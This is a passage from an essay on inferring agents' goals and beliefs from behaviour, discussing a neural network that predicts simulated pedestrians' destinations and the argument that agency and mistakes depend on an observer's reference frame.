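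The researchers trained a neural network to infer a pedestrian's desires and beliefs from their routes. One part of the network estimates the pedestrian's desires from ten earlier trips. Another part estimates their beliefs by comparing those desires with five recent trips. If someone often went to a certain café but has stopped going, the network can infer that they think it is closed. A third part uses both estimates and the route so far to predict where the pedestrian is going.

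Because the desires and beliefs are separate, Doering and colleagues could change one and see how the prediction changed. When they replaced a pedestrian's desires with a preference for another type of activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places suited to that activity. When they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's beliefs, the network gave that place a lower probability, although they describe the overall effect as complex. The network predicted destinations better than one that saw only the current route, and roughly as well as one that had the same training but didn't have to base its predictions on the estimated desires and beliefs.

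These are the right counterfactuals to ask about, but the simulation makes them easier to answer. Suppose a pedestrian chooses a café on half of its trips and likes all four cafés equally, so it visits each on 12.5% of trips. If it comes to believe falsely that one is closed, it will visit each of the others on about 16.7% of trips. It will do exactly the same if it stops liking that café, so its trips can't show whether it has a false belief or a new preference. The network can treat the change as a false belief only because preferences in the simulation never change.

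Doering and colleagues trained the network on the simulated pedestrians' true desires and beliefs, and they don't claim that anyone could identify these from behaviour alone. They also assume that pedestrians take sensible routes, and accept that if the routes were very irrational, we couldn't use them to tell where someone wants to go. With real people, we could tell the pedestrian that the café is open. If they go back, they were probably wrong about its opening hours, and if they don't, they probably no longer want its coffee.

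### Does the answer depend on a frame?

If identifying a goal always requires extra assumptions, perhaps there is no answer independent of them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices an observer makes before measuring anything. The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use when asking whether it causes its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

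The choice about goals is the most relevant to mistakes. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe anything that produces an output as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help us predict behaviour. Abel and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann among those who have explored such principles, and describe the choice of principle as arbitrary.

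How we classify a mistake also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, who may treat the stick as part of themselves or as an object they are holding. Similarly, if we count only the rat as the agent, a misleading lamp makes it misperceive where the food is, but if we count the lamps as part of the agent too, the same error is an internal fault.

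Abel and colleagues seem to be right that some such choices are unavoidable, but whether they are arbitrary is less clear. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet physicists don't consider it a matter of taste. They have exact rules for converting measurements from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. They say they haven't defined frames mathematically or proved their claim formally, and they leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain.

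Prediction can rule out many frames. An observer who says that the broken thermostat wants 20° and one who says that it wants the temperature on its dial will predict different behavior after someone repairs it. If we say that the original rat wants light, we will expect it to keep following a lamp that always misleads. If it learns to run to the arm before the lit one, we will be wrong wherever we draw the boundary around the rat. But prediction can't rule out the reversed explanation, on which the rat hates food and is extremely bad at avoiding it. An observer who accepts that explanation will predict every trial correctly, but when describing what the rat would have done differently if it had liked food and been good at finding it, can name only the right turn into arm 4.
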